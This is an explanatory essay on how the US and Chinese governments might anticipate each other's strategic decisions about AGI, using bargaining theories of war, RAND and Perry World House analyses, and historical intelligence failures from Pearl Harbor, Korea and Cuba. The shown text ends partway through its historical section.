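# Anticipating how rival great powers will make strategic decisions about AI, as a way to prevent war

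## What does it mean to anticipate a rival's decisions about AI?

Anticipating a rival's decisions about AI means working out in advance which choices another great power's leaders might make, under what conditions and why. Diplomats, intelligence analysts and military planners have long done the same for decisions about missiles, alliances and invasions. They now do it for AI because many officials and researchers expect AI to shift the balance of power between states, perhaps quickly. The rivals that matter most are the United States and China, whose companies build almost all of the most capable systems. Russia has no AI developer near the frontier, but it matters because it has a very large nuclear arsenal. People do this work in the hope that leaders who understand how the other side would probably react will be less likely to stumble into war.

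Suppose that American intelligence agencies tell the president that a Chinese laboratory is about four months away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. The president could wait, speed up American work, propose talks, order a cyberattack on the laboratory or bomb its data centers. The right choice depends on what China's leaders would do with the system and how they would respond to each move. Bombing the laboratory would start a war to prevent very little if they plan to use the system to run factories and hospitals, but waiting might be a serious mistake if they plan to use it against American forces. China's leaders also have to guess what the president will do. If they expect an attack, they have reason to scatter their chips, hide their progress or attack first, and any of these would seem to confirm American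 leaders' worst fears about China's plans.

The case is invented, but people in Washington discuss ones like it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, advises the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes wants officials to prepare for measures as extreme as military strikes on Chinese data centers, as Wilkins reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026). RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, already runs exercises on AGI crises, in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through the problem. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe one in *Infinite Potential*. Participants' responses depended on how much time they thought was left and on whether they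 believed in a first-mover advantage, the lasting lead that the first state to build a technology is expected to gain. No intelligence agency can confirm either belief, because both are about the future.

### The basic terms

AGI has no agreed definition. Stokes uses the term for AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, an essay introducing RAND's work on the subject, include systems that surpass people, and call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". R. David Edelman of MIT, on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), expects no announcement or sudden change to mark AGI's arrival, and thinks it's arguable that a form of it already exists. So two governments could examine the same model and disagree about whether it is AGI. Officials can plan without settling the definition if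 they consider a particular ability instead. For example, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack is made in the belief that the rival is about to attack. Bombing the Chinese laboratory in the example would be preventive, even if the decision were rushed, because the president would fear what China could later do with the system, not an attack already on its way. Evidence for a pre-emptive attack can be observed directly, such as crews fueling missiles, but the case for a preventive one has to rely on a forecast of the rival's future power and aims. Attacks on AI infrastructure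 can also be simple retaliation. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in response to the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers in military history.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. Unintended escalation often begins when one side misreads the other's signal. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team believed its moves showed restraint, while the Chinese team took them for preparations to fight. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power sees a gain in striking first. It depends both on weapons and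 on what each government believes about the other's weapons, so a new technology can disturb stability before anyone uses it.

### Ability, aims and choice

A government can try to learn what a rival can do, what it wants, and how it will make decisions. People often confuse these questions, but a government that answers one correctly can still be wrong about the others.

A rival's ability is the easiest to measure. Chips, power stations and engineers leave traces, and anyone can test a released model. Stokes recommends that Washington build a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the leading systems. Secrecy makes this harder, because public rankings don't include models that a state keeps to itself.

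A rival's aims are harder to judge. Stokes considers four interpretations of China's aims and settles on a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all, in which AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who spoke on the same podcast as Edelman, describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He means that its leaders take AI very seriously and want it in factories, hospitals and government offices, but care much less about who builds AGI first. If that is right, an American president who assumes that China is racing to build AGI has misread its aims. But those aims could change, and Stokes qualifies the claim about AGI with "at least not yet".

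Even someone who knew a rival's abilities and aims perfectly could not be sure how its leader would choose. Imagine two Chinese leaders with the same laboratories and the same wish not to fall under American domination. One thinks an American lead in AGI would be permanent and orders sabotage, while the other expects to catch up within a year and waits. They choose differently because they hold different beliefs about the United States. In real governments, the choice would also depend on the advisers in the room, the time available and the fear of looking weak. How leaders will choose is the part of the problem that bears most directly on war, but there is the least evidence about it because in many cases the leaders have not yet made the decision that outsiders want to know about.

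### The decisions at issue

A strategic decision about AI is one that a state's top leaders make and that affects the state's security. Eight such decisions come up repeatedly.

- Race: put money, chips and electricity into reaching AGI first. RAND has modeled this as a trade-off between the first-mover advantage a state expects and the risks it perceives, among them losing control of the system and a war between great powers.
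- Follow closely: let the rival pay for the discoveries, then adapt them and concentrate on putting AI to use.
- Conceal: hide progress, or hide the lack of it.
- Steal: take the rival's models, methods or chip designs. This is not only a Chinese option. Stokes advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.
- Sabotage: damage the rival's AI systems through infiltrators or cyberattacks. In a passage that Wilkins quotes, Stokes considers that cyberattacks of this sort "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".
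- Strike: destroy data centers or the power supply behind them by force.
- Move against Taiwan: blockade or invade the island whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips.
- Negotiate: seek limits, exchanges of information or rules for a crisis.

Leaders can pick several at once, and a state that negotiates in public may well be stealing in private.

How attractive each choice looks depends on how near AGI seems and which state is closer to it. Stokes divides the competition into four phases. In the first, both states are pursuing AGI and neither has an urgent reason for violence. They must decide how fast to go, how much to reveal and what to take from the other side. In the second, one state is on the cusp of AGI and the other has little time left to stop it. Sabotage, strikes and a move against Taiwan are then most appealing, and the leading state has its strongest reason to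 conceal its progress. In the third, only one state has AGI. The other has failed to prevent this and must decide whether to steal the technology, cripple it or bargain from a weaker position. Stokes stresses that AGI would not by itself give the leading state geopolitical dominance, because that state must apply it to tasks where it is worth the cost, and this may sometimes not work. In the fourth, both states have AGI, and the questions start to resemble those of the nuclear age, such as how each side would use its systems in war and whether the two can agree on limits.

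Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, and then the most dangerous phase would have no visible start. American officials could believe that China was on the cusp of AGI while Chinese officials believed their country was years behind. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, includes a debate over whether the greatest risks lie in this ambiguous period before AGI or in the speed of the race itself.

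### The rivalry in late 2026

American developers lead on most measures, and their lead has grown toward the end of 2026. The latest figures come from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that scores models on a set of tests. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places on December 8. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap was 4 points. Some of the widening comes from a new version of the test, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks that models must carry out alone, where Chinese models do worse. But the best American score also rose by 7 points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose by 1.

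News coverage earlier in the year gave a different picture. In April, Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that only 2.7 percent separated the two countries' top models. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI had "all but erased" the American lead. As late as October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

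China's lag is clearer when estimated in months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a possible lag of up to nine months. Kimi K3 looked weaker on skills that matter to security. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found it significantly below the newest leading models at cyber tasks. Seven to nine months is probably the fairest summary of the year, although the same gap between two models can be described as a few percentage points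 or a few months.

A single number also doesn't show where Chinese ability comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China builds with its own chips, talent and data from what it derives from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). They would rather ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. The distinction is useful for anticipating a rival's decisions because a state that depends on its rival's progress has more reason to follow closely and less reason to sabotage it. American export controls on chips add to the dependence, and Chan thinks they are slowing Chinese laboratories in the near term. But Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies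 at the frontier against dozens of strong Chinese ones, so the failure or destruction of one Chinese laboratory would change less than the loss of an American one.

Leaders act on the estimate they believe, and estimates of the American lead over China in AI vary widely. Asked in June how long the lead was, Edelman said three, six or 18 months, depending on whom you ask. At about the same time, President Trump was saying that the United States led "by a lot", while others in Washington argued that any slowdown would hand China the race. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, considers that last argument a misreading of Beijing's capabilities. Still, the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks.

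### Anticipation and prediction

A prediction names an outcome, ideally with a probability and a date, such as a 5 percent chance that China blockades Taiwan before 2029. Anticipation can also mean working out what a rival would do under certain conditions. For example, if Chinese leaders come to believe that an American company is months from AGI and that its lead would last, sabotage will look much better to them than following. Even without knowing whether Chinese leaders will ever believe this, American officials can watch for the belief and may be able to influence it.

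The conditional form suits decisions that nobody has made yet and that depend on what one's own side does. It also works better than a prediction when a warning prevents the event it describes. If officials foresee sabotage and harden their data centers, the sabotage may never come, and anyone scoring the warning as a prediction would mark it wrong. However, anticipation is harder to check. An analyst who lists eight options and attaches a condition to each can hardly be wrong, but the list is not much help unless the analyst also says which conditions hold now and what evidence would change the assessment. Stokes calls his own method "informed speculation", a term that also fits much of the field.

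Researchers and analysts anticipate a rival's decisions in four main ways. Some build formal models, reducing the rivalry to a few players, options and payoffs, and calculate what each player would do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that in the simplest version of its model, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring both more growth. Others study speeches, budgets, military movements and secret intelligence to judge what a rival's leaders intend. A third group runs exercises that put people in the leaders' place, either in wargames, where opposing sides' decisions change what happens next, or in tabletop exercises, where participants discuss how to respond to a scripted crisis. Some researchers now assign the adversary's role to large language models, which are AI systems trained on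 text, and study what the models choose.

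## Why could a rival's beliefs about AI lead to war?

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually some division of it that both would have preferred to fighting. Political scientists who study war as bargaining ask why leaders fail to agree on one. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which much later work builds on, argues that rational leaders can end up at war because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that it has reason to hide or exaggerate, or because neither can be sure that the other will keep a deal. Both problems apply to AI, but doubt about whether a deal will last is more dangerous, because it can lead a state to attack today over what it expects a rival to do with AI years from now.

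### Hidden strength

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought their forces would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. If the Russians had known this too, they might have made concessions and avoided a war that neither government wanted for its own sake. But they would have had no reason to believe a Japanese claim of strength, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have helped Russia to stop it.

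AI makes such mistakes easier. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, so two governments are likely to judge its effect on the balance of power differently. A secret cyberattack could also cripple one side's systems before a confrontation without that side knowing. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win. A government with an unusually good hacking model is in much the same position as Japan in 1904, because demonstrating the model would show the rival what to repair.

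Telling the rival the truth doesn't solve the problem. Fearon shows that when a state gives up nothing and risks nothing by making a statement, it does best to say whatever will get it the better deal, so its rival learns nothing from the statement. In July 1914 the German secretary of state told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. States can make their words believable by taking steps they would be reluctant to take if they were bluffing, such as mobilizing troops, but those steps can make war more likely.

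### Promises that a rising state can't keep

War is possible even when neither side is hiding anything. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues this partly from the example of the 1930s, when Britain and France offered Hitler one concession after another while they were unsure what he wanted. By 1939 the British were surer of his aims. This made war more likely, and they fought because they had learned that they were unwilling to satisfy him.

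Two well-informed states can still go to war because of a commitment problem, in which the rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer such a promise to a war. But both know that the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, and no higher authority can enforce it. So the declining state may attack while it still has a chance.

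Only a large, rapid shift in power can cause this, not ordinary growth in a rival's power. Powell finds that if the shift is large and rapid enough, the side that gains from it is certain to want to break its earlier promises. He sees the same mechanism in preventive wars, in pre-emptive attacks where striking first brings an advantage, and in disputes over things that would make their owner stronger in the next dispute. AI chips and the factories that make them seem to belong in this last group.

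### A worked example

A simplified version of the argument shows how much depends on belief. Two states divide a prize, such as territory, trade or influence, worth 1 in every period. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize from then on. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 now and p2 later, and the damage would reduce its payoff by c in every period. It values a gain in the next period at d times the same gain now. If d = 0.9, receiving the whole prize forever is worth 10.

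Fighting now is worth (p1 − c) / (1 − d) to the declining state. If it keeps the peace, the most that the rising state can offer it in this period is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state will concede only as much as it takes to prevent a war, which is p2 − c per period. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + d(p2 − c) / (1 − d). The declining state attacks if fighting is worth more, and the comparison simplifies to:

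p1 − d × p2 > (1 − d)(1 + c)

Suppose d = 0.9 and the declining state has an even chance of winning now (p1 = 0.5). The outcome depends on what its leaders expect.

| What the leaders expect | p1 − d × p2 | (1 − d)(1 + c) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning falls to 0.45; war costs 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.11 | Peace |
| Chance of winning falls to 0.2; war costs 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.11 | War |
| Chance of winning falls to 0.2; war costs 3, as a nuclear war might | 0.32 | 0.40 | Peace |

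If the declining state's leaders expect their chance of winning a war to fall only to 0.45, the rising state can prevent war by giving up 85 percent of the prize in this period. If they expect it to fall to 0.2, no offer is enough. Both sides would do better with an equal split forever, worth 5 to each, than with war, which is worth only 4 to each if both suffer the same damage. But the rising state would have no reason to keep giving up half, because from the next period on the declining state would have to settle for a tenth of the prize.

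Leaders attack if p2 is below about 0.433. They keep the peace if they expect a 45 percent chance of winning but attack if they expect 43 percent, a difference too small for any intelligence agency to detect. They may attack even if they think AI will probably change nothing. If they see a three-in-four chance that AI will leave their chance of winning at 0.5 and a one-in-four chance that it will cut it to 0.2, the average is 0.425, which is low enough for them to attack.

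The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.2 in ten equal steps instead of one, the left-hand side would never rise above 0.077, and the declining state would not go to war at any step. Patience makes war more attractive. A less patient leader, with d = 0.5, would not fight even if the chance of winning were about to fall to 0.2, because the losses would come too late to matter much.

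In the nuclear case, the condition understates the argument for peace, because it allows the rising state to take more than the whole prize. Giving up everything would leave a state with zero, compared with −25 if it fought. With p2 at 0.2, the declining state would attack only if it expected the damage from war to be less than 0.4. So a government would attack a nuclear power only if it believed either that it could keep the fighting limited or that its rival meant to destroy it, a loss that the model leaves out.

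### What leaders would have to believe about AI

Rivals rarely gain on each other fast enough to lead to war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid shifts in economic power exceedingly rare. AGI might cause such a shift. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

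Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, ask whether AGI could tempt states into preventive war. They use AGI in its usual broad sense and leave aside the question of whether or when anyone will build it. Their framework has four variables:

- the expected shift in the balance of power, including its size and speed
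- how well the available forms of preventive attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger

The first three correspond roughly to p2, p1 and c in the worked example. The example takes the fourth for granted by assuming that the rising state will use its strength as soon as it can. Real leaders may not assume this. Canada, for example, doesn't plan a war every time the American economy grows faster than its own.

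Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios of preventive war and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The final version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. One possible reason for the difference, based on the bargaining model, is that a state that has just built AGI has its greatest advantage, expects to lose it when the rival catches up, and knows what its own system can do. A state that wants to prevent a rival's monopoly has to act on a forecast and from a weaker position. Given the standings in late 2026, this would make the United States the more likely attacker.

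No state has ever gone to war over AI, so "unlikely" is a judgment, and some disagree with it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and argues that there is a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops it. The essay calls such a war pre-emptive, though it would be preventive. The RAND study is closer to this view than its low estimate suggests, because that estimate depends on beliefs that could change. According to passages from the study quoted by Clark (2025) in the AI newsletter *Import AI 430*, the risk is highest if leaders think that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Leaders might go to war if they expected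 to end up at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them and thought that they could attack without starting a general war.

The same study finds less danger if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, since a state that is behind can then expect to catch up. Clark argues that advisers who persuade government leaders that AI will transform the world may make an attack more likely, but that leaving leaders uninformed isn't safe either.

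In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about how fast AGI is approaching and what it would do matter more to deterrence than the facts. For AI to lead to war, leaders must have a reason to use force that they would otherwise lack, and they must decide that force is worth the risks. Mueller lists four powers that AGI's advocates have said it could give a state: irresistible offensive forces, protection against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate a rival's politics. A rival could fear any of these even if none was technically possible.

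This argument is based on logic, not on evidence of what Chinese or American leaders believe. But it shows that beliefs can prevent an attack as well as cause one. Mueller notes that China's leaders may prefer to follow closely behind the Americans, and would then rather spy on American laboratories than destroy them. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

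Beliefs about cost are just as important, and they vary with the kind of attack. Missiles and bombers are expensive and everyone knows who sent them, but an attacker can sabotage a data center or corrupt a model cheaply, and perhaps secretly. Mueller points out that when an attack costs almost nothing, even a tiny chance of success may be enough to justify it. But a cheap attack could lead to a far more destructive war. In the worked example, suppose that leaders expect their chance of winning to fall to 0.2 and think that an attack would cost 0.1 if it stayed limited and 3 if it turned nuclear. They should attack only if they put the chance of its turning nuclear below about 10 percent, but nobody has data from which to estimate that chance.

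### Is the time before AGI the most dangerous?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the greatest danger is uncertainty, and that it will be worst before AGI arrives. Her chapter in the Perry World House collection starts from the security dilemma, an idea she takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. When a state arms to protect itself, its rivals often can't tell whether it is preparing to attack. They assume the worst and arm too, and eventually striking early may look safer than waiting. Kreps sees this pattern between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's plans and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

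Kreps expects AI to make the dilemma worse. States can photograph a rival's missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. Companies do most of the leading work on their own timetables, so a rival may mistake a commercial release for a government decision. The longer the race lasts, the more chances states have to misjudge each other. She therefore argues that a faster race could be safer, provided governments can see enough of one another's progress through published tests, the scale of computing and other signs. Once AGI existed, it could help leaders predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

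Kreps's argument depends mostly on this proviso. She concedes that a state which reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may end up worse off, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to promote secrecy. If they are right, going faster would shorten the period of ambiguity but make rivals' progress harder to judge while it lasted. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher whose chapter in the same collection opposes hers, sees speed itself as a danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security to stay ahead.

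Openness, Kreps's remedy, helps when states might fight because they have misjudged each other. It does much less to solve the commitment problem, which arises when a state correctly sees that its rival is about to become far stronger. A faster race makes that shift in power more abrupt, which is the condition under which Powell expects bargaining to fail. Seeing American test results every week might reassure the Chinese government, but it might also reveal that China had only a month left to act. Kreps is probably right that ambiguity is dangerous, but removing it would make war less likely only if each side could tolerate what it learned.

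Kreps's timeline may also be too long. She assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, though its precursors might come sooner. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If his forecast is closer, governments have much less time to build the shared methods of measurement that Kreps relies on.

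### Would AGI make a nuclear power safe to attack?

Fearon himself makes the strongest case against all these fears. Thirty years after his article on the causes of war, he wrote a chapter for the Perry World House collection arguing that AGI is unlikely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons. He writes that these weapons matter less for their size than because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population about 7 percent the size of America's. Before 1945, a state like this with no strong ally would have been almost helpless against a determined great power. With nuclear weapons, North Korea is fairly secure from invasion, despite America's thousands of extra warheads and enormous wealth.

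Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the prize. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the prize matters at least as much as its strength. AGI could change this only if it let its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a single strike, or stop nearly every weapon the enemy launched in return.

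Destroying the defender's forces would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores of weapons, and hitting them all at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so even a brilliant AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could deploy more decoys, and it could move submarines into lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai if they became easy to detect in the oceans. To guard against hacking, it could physically separate its command systems from outside networks and fall back on codes printed on paper. Fearon also draws on Edward Geist, who argues that lack of information and complexity would make some of the necessary calculations impossible for any computer.

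Fearon thinks a perfect defense would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course at random, and being more intelligent doesn't help a defender predict a random turn without the information that determines it. If missile defenses became nearly perfect, an enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or send them into its harbors on underwater drones. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses.

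Faster economic growth wouldn't change this much either. It takes time to get new designs through factories, budgets and military training, and even the richest country still can't safely invade one that can destroy its cities. In terms of the worked example, Fearon's argument is that p2 would hardly fall where a nuclear power's survival is at stake, and that c is enormous for anyone who attacks one. A state that fell behind in AI would therefore have little reason to start a war and a very strong reason not to. He concludes that a rival's progress toward AGI doesn't justify intensive arms racing or attacking first. He is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

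He acknowledges some dangers. AGI could make a first strike more effective, though not perfect, and the arms race to restore the balance would carry its own risks. It could also help a state seize territory that is not vital to a nuclear opponent. In one of his examples, China attacks Taiwan and uses AI-assisted targeting to disable American forces in the region early on. His argument is much more reassuring about the conquest of the American or Chinese homeland than about an attack on Taiwan or the sabotage of a data center.

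### How each side answers the other

Rendall and colleagues accept several reasons to doubt that AI will cause a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction rather than go to war over it. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's program, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. No country has gone to war with a nuclear power to stop it from training software, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power starting a war because the other was doing something that looked harmless.

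They answer that leaders might still run the risk if the alternative looked bad enough. They cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war to keep the Soviet Union from gaining a decisive advantage. The crisis shows that a leader may accept a real chance of nuclear war over a shift in power, which is roughly what Fearon's auction predicts, but it doesn't show that a leader would bomb a rival because of a forecast. President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, and he still chose a blockade and a bargain over the air strikes that some of his advisers wanted.

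The science-fiction argument is getting weaker. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China proposed a program for reaching AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In September 2026, President Trump wrote, as Rendall and colleagues quote him, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, and a government that truly feared being at China's mercy would be unlikely to do that. American leaders seem to think AI matters a great deal without yet believing in the sudden, permanent shift that the RAND study describes as most dangerous.

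Disbelief of this kind could also end abruptly. Rendall and colleagues think that an attack would be especially likely if a rival's leading systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Leaders who had ignored the subject for years might then have only weeks to decide what to do, or less if progress were fast enough. IAPS, a think tank that works on AI policy, estimates in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China would probably have time to notice and respond if the leap to superintelligence took months or years. An unexpected breakthrough might catch China off guard, but IAPS considers that less likely because progress has been steady. A slower leap would give governments more time both to negotiate and to plan an attack.

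Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also object to his remark that nobody can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. They point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

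Fearon anticipated something like this argument, and compares such arguments to Calvinball, the *Calvin and Hobbes* game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, he argues, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, including one's own, since no government could be trusted with such powers. His objection seems right as far as policy goes. The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to be certain, but it gives a president no way to tell a real threat to the nuclear balance from an imaginary one. An intelligence agency could at least look for the things on Fearon's list of obstacles.

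Rendall and colleagues have a better reply, which doesn't depend on what superintelligence can do. They write that fears of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a nuclear attack in cold blood because AI has improved the odds of success. He sees more risk in an intense crisis or the opening of a war, when each side fears that the other is about to strike. Both accounts therefore suggest that the danger lies in a confrontation that starts over something else, most plausibly Taiwan, in which one government suspects that the other's AI has found its own submarines and has only hours to decide whether that is true.

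## How have governments misread their rivals before?

Japan attacked the United States in 1941 for much the same reason as the declining state in the worked example. Its navy was about 70 percent as strong as the American navy that year, and its planners expected American shipbuilding to cut that ratio to about 30 percent by 1944. Japan was also running out of fuel because the United States had cut off its oil after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan's leaders were broadly right about these trends but misjudged the American public. They hoped that after some early defeats the United States would accept a settlement that let Japan keep its conquests in Asia. The attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7 united Americans behind a war that ruined Japan.

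American leaders misread Japan too. Their codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages, and on November 27, 1941, Washington warned its Pacific commanders that war might be close. But they expected an attack on Southeast Asia or the Philippines, not on Pearl Harbor, where about 2,400 Americans died. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter explains the surprise by distinguishing signals, the evidence that points to what a rival is about to do, from noise, the much larger body of evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. One signal came in September, when Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu which ships lay in which parts of the harbor. The request stands out in hindsight, but at the time it was mixed in with similar requests about other ports and reports of Japanese moves elsewhere. The army commander in Hawaii was worried about sabotage,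 so he had his planes parked close together where guards could watch them, which made them easy to bomb.

American officials thought it safe to cut off Japan's oil, a misjudgment that noise doesn't explain. Dean Acheson, then at the State Department, said that no rational Japanese could expect an attack on the United States to bring Japan anything but disaster. He was mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival reasons as one would oneself. The attack did lead to disaster for Japan, but its leaders chose it because they thought that peace would mean giving up their empire or slowly running out of oil.

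### Korea, 1950

In the fall of 1950, American-led forces drove the North Korean army back toward the Chinese border. American intelligence was wrong about both whether China would enter the war and how well its army would fight if it did. *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950* (Cohen, 1988) stresses the second question, which most histories neglect.

On October 12, 1950, the CIA judged that China probably would not intervene on a full scale that year unless the Soviet Union had decided on a global war. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) traces this judgment to a belief in Washington that Moscow made the decisions for every communist government. China's foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, had already told the Indian ambassador that China would fight if American troops entered North Korea. Acheson, by then secretary of state, said that it would be "sheer madness"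 for China to intervene. But Mao feared for China's border and his own regime, and on October 13 China's leaders decided to intervene even without Soviet military support. Rose thinks that American scholars of China might have corrected the mistake if the anti-communist accusations of the time had not silenced them.

General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo made a different mistake. It followed the Chinese buildup across the border fairly well, but assumed that the Chinese army was a larger, poorer version of the North Korean one, which American aircraft had badly damaged. Chinese units had few trucks, radios or heavy guns. As Cohen explains, this made them harder to find, because they sent messages by runner and attacked at night from close range. They also deceived the Americans by withdrawing in early November after a short offensive. Their commander later wrote that he had wanted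 to look weak and draw the enemy in. On November 25 the headquarters put Chinese strength in Korea at about 70,000, but there were about 300,000. The main attack began within two days. It drove the American-led forces back some 200 miles, and the war went on until 1953.

Cohen blames bad analysis rather than noise. The Americans had enough evidence to judge accurately, but not so much that it overwhelmed them.

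### Cuba, 1962, and Israel, 1973

By September 1962 Soviet weapons were pouring into Cuba. On September 19 the US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that the buildup was meant to protect Fidel Castro's government. They considered whether the Soviet Union would send missiles able to reach American cities, but judged this "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On October 14 an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

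Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, writes in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that a later inquiry found only eight reports suggesting such missiles. He thought two or three of them should have made analysts stop and think, but those arrived too late. Without direct evidence, his analysts relied on precedent. They reasoned that Soviet leaders, who had been cautious in earlier crises and surely knew how Americans felt about Cuba, would not take such a risk. Kent concluded that his office had failed because it "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He took some comfort in having judged the American reaction better than Khrushchev had. CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964) partly supports him, since it found that Khrushchev changed his mind about the likely American response while the missiles were being deployed.

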